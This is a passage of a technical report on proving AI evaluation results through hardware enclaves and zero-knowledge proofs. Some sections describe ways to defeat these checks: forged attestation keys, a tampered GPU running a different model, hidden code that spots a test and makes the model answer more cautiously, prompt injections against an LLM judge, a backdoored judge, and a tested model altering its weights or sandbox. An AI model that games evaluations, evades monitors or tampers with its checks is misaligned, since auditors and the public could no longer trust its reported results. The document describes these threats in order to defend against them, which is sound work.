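Laminator added at most 0.35 per cent to the running time of an accuracy test. Most of the extra time was spent on hashing files and on the hardware signature, which took about 25 milliseconds. The longest training run lasted two and a half days, and attesting to it took an eighth of a second. These figures compare Laminator with the same job run in an enclave without it, so they exclude any slowdown from SGX itself.

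A single inference, by contrast, may take less time than the signature. For the smallest model, attestation added 3,955 per cent to the running time. Duddu and colleagues propose the same remedy as AIR, a signing key that the hardware attests to only once. Their results table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17 to 1.17 per cent, but the times in the same table show that these figures are ratios, so the overhead is 17 to 117 per cent. In the highest case, signing added 0.88 milliseconds to a job of 0.75 milliseconds. For most of the models, the bulk of this overhead comes from rehashing the model file for every answer, which a service that keeps its model in memory would do only once.

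### What a zkSNARK proves

The name stands for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. In an evaluation, the prover wants to convince people of this statement:

I know weights W such that H(W) = h and f(x, W) = y

Here f is the model's architecture, x is a question and y is the answer. "Zero-knowledge" means readers learn h, x and y but nothing more about W. "Succinct" means the proof is short and quick to check. "Non-interactive" means the prover can publish the proof with no exchange of messages. It is called an "argument" because its security assumes that the prover has limited computing power.

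To make a zkSNARK, software first translates the model into a circuit, a long list of equations between whole numbers. The prover runs the model, fills in every intermediate value, and shows that all the equations hold.

A reader can check this faster than by redoing the calculation because random tests catch errors cheaply. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose someone claims that AB = C for matrices with n rows and columns. The usual way to multiply them takes n³ multiplications. Instead, a checker can choose a random vector r and test whether

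A(Br) = Cr

which takes only 3n². For n = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong anywhere, the test passes with probability at most 1/p. A reader who isn't allowed to see A can't do this directly. The prover therefore commits to all the values first, much as a developer commits to a file by publishing its hash, and the protocol applies random tests of this kind to the committed values.

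### From single answers to a score

South and colleagues use ezkl, a toolkit that can turn models in the common ONNX format into circuits. The developer runs the benchmark as usual and then makes one proof per question, each containing the same H(W).

The simplest way to publish the result is to bundle all the proofs. Anyone can check them and add up the right answers. Readers can also calculate things the developer didn't report, such as whether a face recogniser does worse on some groups of people. But the bundle reveals all the outputs, and a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. The developer can avoid this by creating one more proof, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the answers give the reported score. It then publishes only this proof, H(W) and the score. This step takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the code that calculates the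 score.

The same method can link the score to a product. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that the answer came from a model with hash H(W). South and colleagues suggest giving answers immediately and proving which model produced them later, perhaps only when someone asks.

zkSNARK proving times grow with the number of operations in the model. A digit classifier with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds per inference, and an image classifier with 19,800 took 3.1. The largest job was nanoGPT, a small language model with 250,000 parameters, which took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking the proof took under three seconds.

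A language model produces one token per inference. Proving 500 one-token answers from nanoGPT one after another with zkSNARKs would take 16 days, and Llama 3.1 8B is 32,000 times larger. Laminator tested a face classifier with 9.2 million parameters on 11,853 images in 11.4 minutes. South and colleagues' image classifier would need about ten hours for the same number of images, at 3.1 seconds each, even though it is far smaller. The two groups used different machines, but that hardly explains the gap.

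### Trusting a chip maker or trusting mathematics

Russinovich and colleagues argued in 2024 that confidential computing can stand in for zero-knowledge proofs. To prove an accuracy figure, an enclave can load W, check its hash and sign h, x and y. This establishes the same statement as the zkSNARK but takes only an ordinary run and a signature. An enclave can also run any program, whereas a zkSNARK needs a circuit. If a benchmark asks a model to write code, that code has to run before anyone can grade it. An enclave can run it easily, but South and colleagues say this step is much harder to prove in zero knowledge.

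Someone can fake a Laminator score with a signing key from one genuine SGX chip, which researchers have managed to obtain, or with Intel's cooperation. The person most likely to cheat is the developer, who may well own the machine and can take it apart. A zkSNARK's security doesn't depend on the prover's machine, so a correct verifier will reject a false proof however the developer tampers with the machine.

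The reader instead has to trust that the cryptographic assumptions hold, that the circuit computes the model, and that the verification software has no serious bug. The scheme that South and colleagues use also depends on a public file generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. In practice, many people contribute to such a file, and it is safe if at least one of them deleted their share of the secret numbers.

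Both systems hide the weights from the reader, although the zkSNARK reveals the general architecture. Hiding the questions from the developer is harder. Whoever computes a zkSNARK needs both the weights W and the questions x, and "zero-knowledge" protects data only from those who read the proof. The developer therefore can't make the proof without seeing the questions, and the auditor can't make it without the weights. An enclave can accept secret inputs from both, so a zkSNARK on its own couldn't have replaced the enclave in the Gemini pilot.

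### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

Proofs for language models have become much faster since 2024. zkLLM, published that year, already handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds per forward pass (one run of a text through the model) for Llama 2 13B, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. It also estimates that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, but this assumes a separate proof for each token. One proof can cover all the tokens, because once the answer exists, a single pass through the whole text gives the model's prediction at every position.

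*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies in this way. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, proving 4,096 tokens on one graphics card took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. However, the proof is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal secret weights, and recommends the system for open models.

The largest language model with published zero-knowledge proofs of inference appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic released the proving system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Its researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the prover has to handle only those. An earlier system, VerInf, took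 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, or 51 seconds per token, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model | Parameters | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 s per forward pass | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.023 s per token | No |
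| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 0.009 s per token | Yes |

The last two figures are averages over long texts and count both input and output tokens. FlashProve processes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at once, so a batch takes nearly four minutes on a single H100, a high-end graphics chip.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token after the prompt, which suits a multiple-choice test. At the reported speed, 500 questions of up to 1,024 tokens would take about 77 minutes to prove. The reader would then have to download 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and check them, which would take almost three hours on one processor thread, or less on several. Combining the proofs into one small proof of the score, as South and colleagues describe, would spare readers this work. An enclave gives readers one short document without that extra step.

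FlashProve and Sable both use hash functions for their commitments, so neither needs a file made from secret numbers. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. That proof doesn't cover the fast verifier that most people would use, though Help Net Security reports that it agreed with the slow Lean version on every test proof. In a dispute, people could run the slow version.

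### The proven model is an integer copy

FlashProve's largest drawback for evaluations is that it proves a different calculation from the one companies normally run. Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. The proof needs an exact result, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

According to Solberg, who works on the rival system, the two versions of Maverick preferred different next tokens at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Over a long answer such differences add up. If each token differed independently with probability 0.068, a 100-token answer would match throughout with probability

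0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

In Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Integer models can still score close to the originals. Solberg found that integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But the proven score belongs to the integer copy, just as the score in *Attestable Audits* belonged to the 4-bit copy.

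*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by checking random samples of the original floating-point calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but changing half of a long answer could easily change its grade. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent of tokens would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

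FlashProve also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, which rules out tests that need long chains of reasoning and most that involve tools. It requires a model that, like Maverick, activates only part of its network at a time, and it doesn't check random sampling. Infobae adds that the time needed to make a proof could leak information about the weights, a problem Anthropic left for later work.

### Property attestation for language models

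*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Laminator's approach to larger models. Three members of its team also worked on Laminator. The system uses confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX together with an NVIDIA H100, and it can attest to fine-tuning, quantization, evaluations and chat sessions.

Large datasets posed a new problem. A training collection can exceed 800 gigabytes, so it stays on a disk outside the enclave, and the program picks records from it in random order. Hashing the whole disk once at the beginning isn't safe, because the machine's operator could change a record afterwards. The enclave therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on the order. In a simple version it adds them up:

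T = Σ h(x_i) mod m, for a very large m

If the operator swaps a record, T changes, but reading the same records in another order gives the same T.

The overhead was below 11 per cent for common operations. The team said it aimed for low overhead compared with confidential computing in the same environment, so, as with Laminator, this figure covers measuring and attesting but not the enclave itself. By contrast, FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as an ordinary system takes to read the same texts.

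Training is the clearest case for enclaves, because an enclave can monitor the entire run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. It reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for the largest, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens, a minute fraction of what such a model trains on.

### Which to use for which model

For classifiers with a few thousand parameters, such as a simple credit-scoring model, a zkSNARK is practical and probably the better choice. At 0.3 seconds per record, a test on 24,000 people takes two hours, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. For models with a few million parameters and thousands of test cases, an enclave needs far less computation, at least compared with general-purpose zkSNARK tools like ezkl.

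An enclave is the practical choice for most evaluations of large language models. It can handle long answers, secret questions and language-model graders, and it can test the same floating-point model that customers use. It is good enough if the main worry is a careless developer, a dishonest employee without access to the hardware, or a cloud company that has no reason to cheat.

Enclave attestation is less convincing against a developer with its own data centre and a well-equipped laboratory, or a government that might put pressure on a chip maker. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Two rival states checking each other's models would have good reason to prefer a zero-knowledge proof, if they can accept short public questions and an integer model. The price needn't rule out such a proof, since the AWS enclave prototype, which had no GPU, already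 cost 48 times as much per token as an ordinary GPU.

If the questions must stay secret and the developer is a capable attacker, the best design may be to run the prover inside an enclave. Both sides would send in their secrets, and the enclave would release the score with a zero-knowledge proof. Someone who broke the chip could steal the weights and the questions but couldn't fake the result.

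## Evaluating large models: enclaves that include GPUs

The AWS prototype would need about 15 hours for 500 questions because its enclave had no GPU, and its model had only 8 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. To generate a token for a single user, the processor has to read every weight from memory once, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth/size of the weights

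If a server's memory delivers 300 gigabytes per second, generation is limited to about two tokens per second, however many cores the processor has. Memory on a high-end GPU is roughly ten times as fast. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which CPU enclaves ran short of memory bandwidth when running Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The review concludes that models of this size need GPU enclaves, even though the hardware costs more.

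Some models are also too large to fit in memory. Google's confidential virtual machine with an H100 has 234 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for the 70-billion-parameter model but not for one with 400 billion parameters, which takes up 800 gigabytes.

Using an ordinary GPU would defeat the purpose of the enclave. The processor protects its own memory, but the weights and the questions would have to travel over a cable to a device that the operator can inspect. The GPU therefore needs its own protection and must prove that the protection is on.

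### How a GPU proves its state

According to NVIDIA, the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available in April 2024. The processor still doesn't let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly. Edgeless Systems, a vendor of confidential-computing software, explains that the processor and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared region of memory outside the enclave. The GPU decrypts what it receives and works on it in plaintext. To protect that plaintext, it blocks outside access to its internal memory and turns off its performance counters, which could leak information through a side channel.

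Attestation of the GPU works much like attestation of the processor:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU its own private key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it measures its firmware as it loads.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU, using a standard protocol called SPDM. The operator's software between them sees only ciphertext.
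4. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns an attestation report, signed with its own key, that contains the nonce and the measurements.
5. A Verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.

NVIDIA offers a service for the last step. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work for Intel and NVIDIA, explain that it fetches the reference values, checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, and returns a signed result as an Entity Attestation Token. When this service is used, NVIDIA vouches for the chip, supplies the reference values and evaluates the evidence. Another party can run the Verifier to provide some separation between these roles, but the certificates and reference values will still come from NVIDIA.

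The reader now has one report about the processor and another about a GPU, and needs to know that the two chips are in the same machine. Putting the same nonce in both reports doesn't prove this, because the operator could forward the nonce to a genuine H100 in another building and present that GPU's report.

The link has to come from the software in the virtual machine, which can tell which GPU is at the other end of its encrypted session. It can check that the report comes from that GPU, refuse to load the model otherwise, and put a hash of the report into the processor's attestation document:

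d = H(K ‖ n ‖ H(GPU report))

Here K is the enclave's public key and n is the nonce. The last item in the AIR draft's formula for Intel TDX can hold this kind of evidence. The processor's signature now also covers the GPU report, and the processor's measurement identifies the software that made the connection. In RFC 9334's terms, the virtual machine is the lead Attester.

### If only the CPU is attested

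Suppose a developer runs the machine and the auditor checks only Intel's report. Even if the test program has the right measurement, P, and computed the right model hash, h_M, the GPU could still be running in ordinary mode. The program would then send the auditor's secret questions to the GPU in plaintext. The score might still be correct, but the developer could copy the questions from the GPU's memory.

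The developer could also falsify the score. To generate each token of an answer, the GPU returns a number for every possible next token, and the program uses these numbers to choose one. A manipulated GPU could ignore the weights it received, run a more cautious model, and return that model's numbers. The program would then grade the wrong model's answers and sign the score together with h_M, and all the checks on the CPU's evidence would still succeed.

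Building such a device would take serious engineering because NVIDIA's driver must accept it as a real GPU, but a developer with its own hardware team is more likely than most to succeed. To defend against this, the measured software can require confidential mode and a valid GPU report before it sends anything to the GPU. Someone who has read that software can then rely on the CPU report alone, because the program would have stopped if the GPU had failed the check. This assumes that nobody can forge the GPU's report, which depends on how well the hardware resists attack.

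The combined check works on rented machines. The security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX with H100s on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* and found that attestation and isolation operated as intended. It also found that Google's machines include start-up firmware that has a measurement but no available source code, so a reader can recognise the firmware without knowing what it does. A reader also has to trust the vendors' verification services.

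### What the protection costs

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and instructions between the processor and the GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) report an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical queries and near zero for larger models and longer texts. Later measurements of the overhead vary far more.

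Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they divide the gap by the throughput of the confidential run, which is slower. The losses relative to the ordinary run are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. Trask and colleagues give an overhead below 5 per cent for their own system, but they take that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and don't report measuring it in the pilot.

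Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token. Most of the wait was probably time in a queue, because they sent the Mistral server ten requests per second and it completed at most about 1.5 per second in a separate test. An auditor has all the questions at the start and only needs the whole batch to finish, so this delay matters little in an evaluation.

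On an H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) measured overheads of 35.0 to 62.8 per cent in tokens per second. The overhead shrank with larger batches and longer inputs because the GPU then spent more of its time computing.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, offer the best explanation of why the figures differ so much. They work for the vendor Confidential.ai, but their method is careful. They used the same machine, disks and GPUs throughout and only switched the protection on or off. Each instruction the processor sent to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. They then simulated one generation step of a language model with a batch size of 8, which took about 181 instructions. Protection slowed the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole step once and submitted it as a single bundle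 (a CUDA graph), it took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

The extra 12 microseconds per instruction account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds lost in the slow version, so something else must cause the rest. But the remedy works on real models. The standard serving software lost 35 to 39 per cent on a single GPU, while a patched version with CUDA graphs lost less than 1 per cent.

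| Test | GPUs | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | About 50 answers at a time | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 20 answers at a time | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Mostly generating text | About 3% |

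The batch sizes for the H100 are estimates, calculated by dividing the server's total speed by the speed of a single answer. None of these tests included the time to start the enclave or check its attestation, except perhaps as background to the measured run. Asad and Grunseid explicitly left both out. In a short test, that fixed delay could add more time than the slowdown.

Even the largest of these slowdowns would add far less to the cost than running without a GPU. The unprotected GPU in the AWS comparison cost 12 cents per 100,000 tokens. If protection cut its speed by 62.8 per cent and the hourly price stayed the same, the cost would rise to 32 cents, compared with $5.80 in the CPU enclave. That increase is also well under the fivefold overhead that the prototype's developers predicted for GPUs.

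### Several GPUs in one server

NVIDIA's first general release covered one GPU per virtual machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so most large models didn't fit unless the developer compressed them heavily. NVIDIA has since added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100s or H200s. It puts the eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a Verifier has 13 components to appraise, including the processor.

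Protected PCIe is faster because it doesn't encrypt the traffic between the GPUs, but this leaves those connections more exposed to someone who can open the server, such as a developer that tests its model in its own data centre. The newer B200 servers encrypt this traffic. As the table shows, Asad and Grunseid found that this causes little slowdown when a model mostly generates text. Four GPUs reached 94 per cent of the throughput of eight, so an auditor could save a good deal of money by using no more GPUs than the model needs. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the GPUs exchange far more data. An attested fine-tuning run would probably slow by a similar amount.

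Using several GPUs in one server is therefore no longer a serious obstacle. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion parameters would fit at 8 bits per weight, leaving about 460 gigabytes for the texts being processed, but at 16 bits it would need a second server.

### ManaTEE, TikTok's evaluation framework

ManaTEE is an open-source system for running evaluations in an enclave. TikTok started it in 2024, and the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium now hosts it. Sun and Choi, who both work for TikTok, present the system in *ManaTEE* as a way to run lm-evaluation-harness, a popular program with many standard benchmarks, on a model whose weights stay secret.

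The developer uploads the model. The developer and the other party, such as a regulator or a customer, agree on an evaluation script, which also goes into the enclave. There, ManaTEE runs the script on the model and signs the results, a nonce, and hashes of the model and the script. It then obtains an attestation report from the hardware. The developer sends the results and the report to the other party, who can check that the enclave was genuine, that it ran the agreed script, and that the model has the expected hash.

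This covers three of the five claims from the start of the report fairly well: the model, the test code and the result. It also covers the settings if they are written into the script. Whether it covers the dataset is less certain, because the list of signed items doesn't include a hash of the questions. The script's hash covers the questions if the script contains them, but if it downloads them during the run, the operator might be able to supply different ones. A separate hash of the dataset would remove this doubt.

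Attestation tokens have a field named eat_nonce, which normally holds the checking party's nonce, but Sun and Choi say that ManaTEE uses it for the model's hash. That hash is the same in every run of the same model, so it can't show that the report is new. The nonce in the signed results can, provided that the signing key is tied to the attested enclave. An auditor should check the code for that link before relying on the system.

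Two of Sun and Choi's claims are also too strong. They want everyone to be confident that the results weren't cherry-picked, but the procedure doesn't prevent or detect withheld runs. They also write that even a malicious script can't take the model out of the enclave, which is true only if ManaTEE restricts what the script may output, as *Attestable Audits* does, or the developer inspects the output first.

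The only enclave technologies Sun and Choi mention are Intel TDX and AMD SEV, which protect the processor and its memory. They don't name a GPU or a tested model, and they report no scores, so their account doesn't show that ManaTEE has evaluated a large model on a confidential GPU, although the design would allow it.

### OpenMined's two pilots

The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) did use a GPU. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it ran on an AMD SEV-SNP machine with an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-2 and the five rows of biology data, from the CAMEL-bio dataset, stood in for real secrets.

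Each organisation first published a mock version of its asset, with the same structure but invented contents, so a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real assets. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, moved the model and the data into the enclave, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut the enclave down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, agreeing what to run. Because the model was so small and there were only five rows of data, the computing time is no guide to how long a real evaluation would take. The important result was that two organisations could approve a computation together and have the enclave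 enforce their agreement. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

The 2026 pilot was harder because it involved real secrets. Besides AVERI's test, it included one by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests used a single H100. Neither Trask and colleagues nor Isaac and colleagues published a score, so the pilot gives the public evidence that the procedure can work but no information about Gemini's safety.

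Google also needed to keep some of its code private, because the software that runs Gemini is a trade secret. PySyft lets a developer hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list, such as adding two tensors (the arrays of numbers that models compute with). None of the approved functions can send data out. But Trask and colleagues decided that rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would take too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this.

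Because of the hidden code, there was less assurance that the software couldn't pass AVERI's prompts to Google. Hidden code could also, in principle, recognise a test and make the model answer more cautiously, and attestation would only confirm that this same code had run. There is no sign that Google did either, but an attestable audit is supposed to make trusting Google unnecessary. Outsiders also can't rebuild Google's enclave operating system exactly, although its source is open, because each build uses private signing keys.

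### Many machines, and models that use tools

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one GPU, but the largest models need several servers. Trask and colleagues name confidential clusters of many machines as their next step. Asad and Grunseid excluded traffic between servers from their measurements and expect it to be structurally harder to protect. The low overheads for one server may therefore not hold for several.

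The proof also grows with the number of servers. Ten servers of the Protected PCIe type have 130 components to appraise, and each server has to check the others before it sends them any part of the model. Otherwise an operator could add an unprotected machine to the cluster, and that machine would receive some of the weights and could change the answers. Each server's attestation document would have to identify the servers it is connected to, just as the hash of a GPU report ties a GPU to its processor. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues add that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal secrets about the model, even when the messages are encrypted.

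Many safety tests now give a model tools such as a command line, a web browser or a network of practice computers to attack. The model's answers then depend on what those tools return. UK AISI also notes that minor changes of method had a large effect on the outcome of earlier joint testing exercises. A proof should therefore cover the tools, the instructions for using them and the limits on time and attempts.

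This is feasible if the tools can run inside the enclave. An auditor could include a code sandbox and a set of practice targets in the test program, so that the measurement or the test's hash covers them. A live website stays outside, but the enclave could prove what the model received by hashing every request and reply and signing the transcript. To prove that the website was genuine, the program would also have to check the site's certificate.

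Internet access also conflicts with secrecy, because a model that searches the web may include part of a secret question in its search. Storing copies of web pages inside the enclave would solve this but make the test less realistic.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights, test program or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. An ordinary start-up measurement can't do this, as they show with their own example of an administrator who edits the code after attestation. The builders would have to prevent changes to those files after start-up, or keep checking them with a monitor that the model can't reach.

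## Cove and auditor-in-a-box: audits among several parties

In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, the participants spent far longer agreeing on what to run than running it. The systems described so far mostly prove that an agreed program ran once, but a working audit may need several programs that feed into one another. The parties also have to agree on those programs even though they distrust each other, and they need a procedure for disputed results.

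Two proposals from 2026 address these needs. *Cove* is a framework for assembling audits from attested steps. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a blog post with a prototype, focuses more on how the parties reach agreement and what they do when the result looks wrong.

### Joining attested steps

Cove's developers object that existing work builds a custom protocol for each kind of audit and must re-establish the chain of trust whenever the parties, their secrets or their trust assumptions change. The three protocols of *Attestable Audits*, for example, are designed to run in a fixed order. Cove would let people combine reusable steps into a workflow with several stages and parties.

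For one step's output to become the next step's checked input, the first enclave has to leave evidence that others can use after it shuts down. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, describe certificates that do this. The enclave uses a hardware-attested key, as in an AIR receipt, to sign hashes of the code, its inputs and its outputs. In simplified form, the certificate from step 1 is

C₁ = Sign(sk₁, H(code₁) ‖ H(input₁) ‖ H(output₁))

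The enclave for step 2 receives the output file with C₁. Before using the file, it checks that genuine hardware attested the signing key, that code₁ is on its list of approved programs, and that the file's hash equals H(output₁). The certificate for step 2 then contains the same hash as H(input₂), so a reader can trace a final score back through every step to the original model.

A chain also gives a dishonest developer more results to choose from. If the developer can do the answering step five times, and the grading step five times for each set of answers, it gets 25 scores, all with valid certificates. Registering each run in a transparency log beforehand helps here too, provided that no later step can start if the log already has an entry for that step and run.

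The hashes show where data came from but don't restrict where it goes next. Suppose the answering step passes the questions and answers to a formatting program that the developer wrote. That program could send the questions to the developer unless something confines it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its manifest lists the participants, datasets and algorithms but doesn't define how data moves between them. *Sharing is caring* (2026) therefore requires every channel between components to be defined, restricted and attested, and an auditor should expect the same of any multi-step audit.

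### Cove's three applications

Cove's developers show how their building blocks can express three kinds of audit, in order of increasing complexity.

Capability-attested inference would give a user a model's answer along with proof that the same model had demonstrated a stated capability. The inference protocol in *Attestable Audits* has a similar purpose.

An attested confidential benchmark runs an auditor's secret test on a developer's secret model and signs the score.

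Bilateral capability verification presumably lets two developers, or two governments, check each other's models. Unlike in a one-sided audit, whichever side learns the other's result first can break off the audit before its own result goes out. A shared enclave could compute both results before releasing either, but whoever operates the machine could still block one of them.

Only the confidential benchmark was demonstrated end to end, and the bilateral case remains a design. The implementation is open source and uses Intel TDX through dstack, a platform from the company Phala for running software in confidential virtual machines.

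Anyone who relies on the implementation also relies on dstack. Phala commissioned a security review, zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), in which two consultants examined parts of the code over about three weeks. zkSecurity found that the build of the start-up firmware still trusted the hypervisor, although an enclave is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. It also found that the production image included a helper program that normally lets the host machine send requests to the virtual machine. According to zkSecurity, Phala responded promptly, but several related components remained unreviewed.

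### A language model as judge

Some audit questions can't be graded against a fixed answer key. For example, finding out whether a developer trained on its model's private reasoning may require reading code and internal records. A simple program can't interpret this material, and a human auditor who reads it will remember the trade secrets it contains.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes running a language model in an enclave, where it reads the secret material, releases only an agreed output, and keeps only what the program stores. The model should be open-weight, so that both parties can examine it and try it on their own examples. With a closed model, one party would have to trust the other's choice. The model might, for instance, have been trained to raise a false alarm whenever it saw a particular technique, and could leak a secret through a legitimate output.

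Openness also helps an attacker, because a developer can download the judge and try prompt injections (text in the data that the model mistakes for instructions) until one works. The post suggests that the enclave choose at random among several approved models, so that a reliable injection has to work on all of them. Each party could also add a private filter that the other can't test attacks against. The filter would have read-only access and could return only a few bits, because otherwise it could leak the data it was checking.

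The prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine hosted by the company Tinfoil. In its worked example, a user uploads chat messages, and an AI company may ask only how many are about work and how many are personal. The enclave checks the question against agreed rules, classifies the messages with an open Gemma model, and releases the totals, with a privacy floor of three. The prototype isn't ready for real secrets, since anyone can currently sign in as both parties and see both sides' data. It also hasn't been tested by a hostile counterparty trying to break it.

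### How reliable is the judge?

*Auditor-in-a-Box* reports no accuracy figure for the judge. Its demo includes a tool that compares prompts by their false positives and false negatives. The tool would help two parties choose a prompt, but it doesn't measure how well the judge will perform on secret data.

The closest test comes from a different project, *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), in which one AI agent planned questions about a code repository and another read the code and answered "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The two agents examined the code behind 21 computer-science papers and gave verdicts on five questions for each.

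Two of the questions asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from the code. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 verdicts were the expected "yes". Rowstron inspected the other five and thought they were correct. With a wrong paper chosen at random, all 42 verdicts were "no".

The other three questions were about the code alone. They asked whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper shouldn't have affected these verdicts, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron gives this as less than 20 per cent, which is true only as a share of all 105 verdicts. Most of the changes seemed to be in borderline cases, where an audit result often matters most.

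A random wrong paper is also an easy test, because a dishonest developer would submit something much closer to the truth. More encouragingly, when Rowstron's system compared its own code with a draft of the paper, it found that the code lacked the promised limits on the number of questions. That is a single case, though. The experiment used Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet and only emulated the enclave, so it gives little evidence of how a smaller open model would perform inside a real one.

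### What both sides agree beforehand

In *Auditor-in-a-Box*, the parties write a Plan that specifies the inputs, every processing step and the outputs. They sign the exact text of each piece of Python code. For each language-model step, they name the model and the rules it must follow. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* uses the same kind of document to limit what an AI company may look for in customers' chats. Both sides must sign again to change the scope, and the enclave never runs a query outside it.

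The signed Plan settles matters between the two parties, but an outsider may want proof that they didn't change the rules once they had seen a result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, an April 2026 proposal by Kemal Bicakci, has a mechanism for this. A funding agency wants a language model to help score applications but doesn't want applicants to learn the scoring rubric and write for it. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a public reference manifest:

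R = {H(model), H(rubric), H(prompt template), H(runtime software)}

The manifest goes into a transparency log before any evaluation begins. Each evaluation comes with an attestation, which an independent Verifier compares with R. The rubric stays secret, but if the agency replaced it after seeing who applied, the hash would change. In an audit of an AI model, the manifest would fix the judge, its grading instructions and the test program in the same way.

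The log has to show which manifest was in force. Otherwise an agency could register five manifests in advance and use whichever favours the applicant it prefers. Bicakci also points out a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium maintain it.

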